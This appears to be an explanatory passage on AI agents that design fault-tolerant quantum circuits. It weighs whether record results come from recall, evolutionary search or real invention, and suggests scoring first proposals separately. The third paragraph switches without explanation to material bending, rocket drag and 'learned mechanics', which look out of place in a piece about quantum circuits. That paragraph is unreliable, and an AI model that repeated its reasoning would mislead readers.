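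The results still depend on the quality of the proposals as well as on the search. Earlier searches of this kind used fairly weak models over many generations. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports that a few generations are enough with leading models, and that GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest one tested, was far more likely than the others to set new records. A stronger model may propose better circuits because it remembers more techniques, understands better how they fit together, or uses software tools more skilfully. Without tools, the search took longer and produced deeper circuits, which need more successive steps.

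Agents' notes can help separate these possibilities. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), each design came with notes on how it worked. Some agents had to move information between qubits using as few swaps as possible. The record-setting programs scored each swap by its effect 30 to 40 steps later, and used the fact that a route needs the same number of swaps when read backwards. Using that symmetry suggests more than blind trial and error, though an agent could have recalled the trick from a similar routing problem.

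These results are also limited evidence of whether models' designs rest on physics. The evaluator checked whether Claude's circuits calculated correctly and counted their operations. Designing them did not require predicting how a material bends or how air slows a rocket, and the reported reductions were calculated, not measured on a quantum computer. The circuits are better evidence that models can devise new algorithms than that they have learned mechanics.

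Later attempts are even weaker evidence about first attempts, because a circuit that has gone through hours of scoring and revision could have started out poor. The initial proposals therefore need their own scores. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), which covers programs for puzzles and for correcting errors in quantum computers, scores the best of a set number of independent proposals separately from programs that an evolutionary search has refined.

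Since Gu and colleagues' code and test rules are public, a tester could do the same with their eight tasks. The tester would collect perhaps 100 circuits for each task from fresh sessions, with no feedback, and report the typical cost as well as the lowest. If a typical first circuit cost less than the published one, search couldn't explain the result, although recombination still could. If the first circuits cost about as much as published ones and only the revised circuits cost less, the model could have started from recall and reached something new through the evaluator's feedback.
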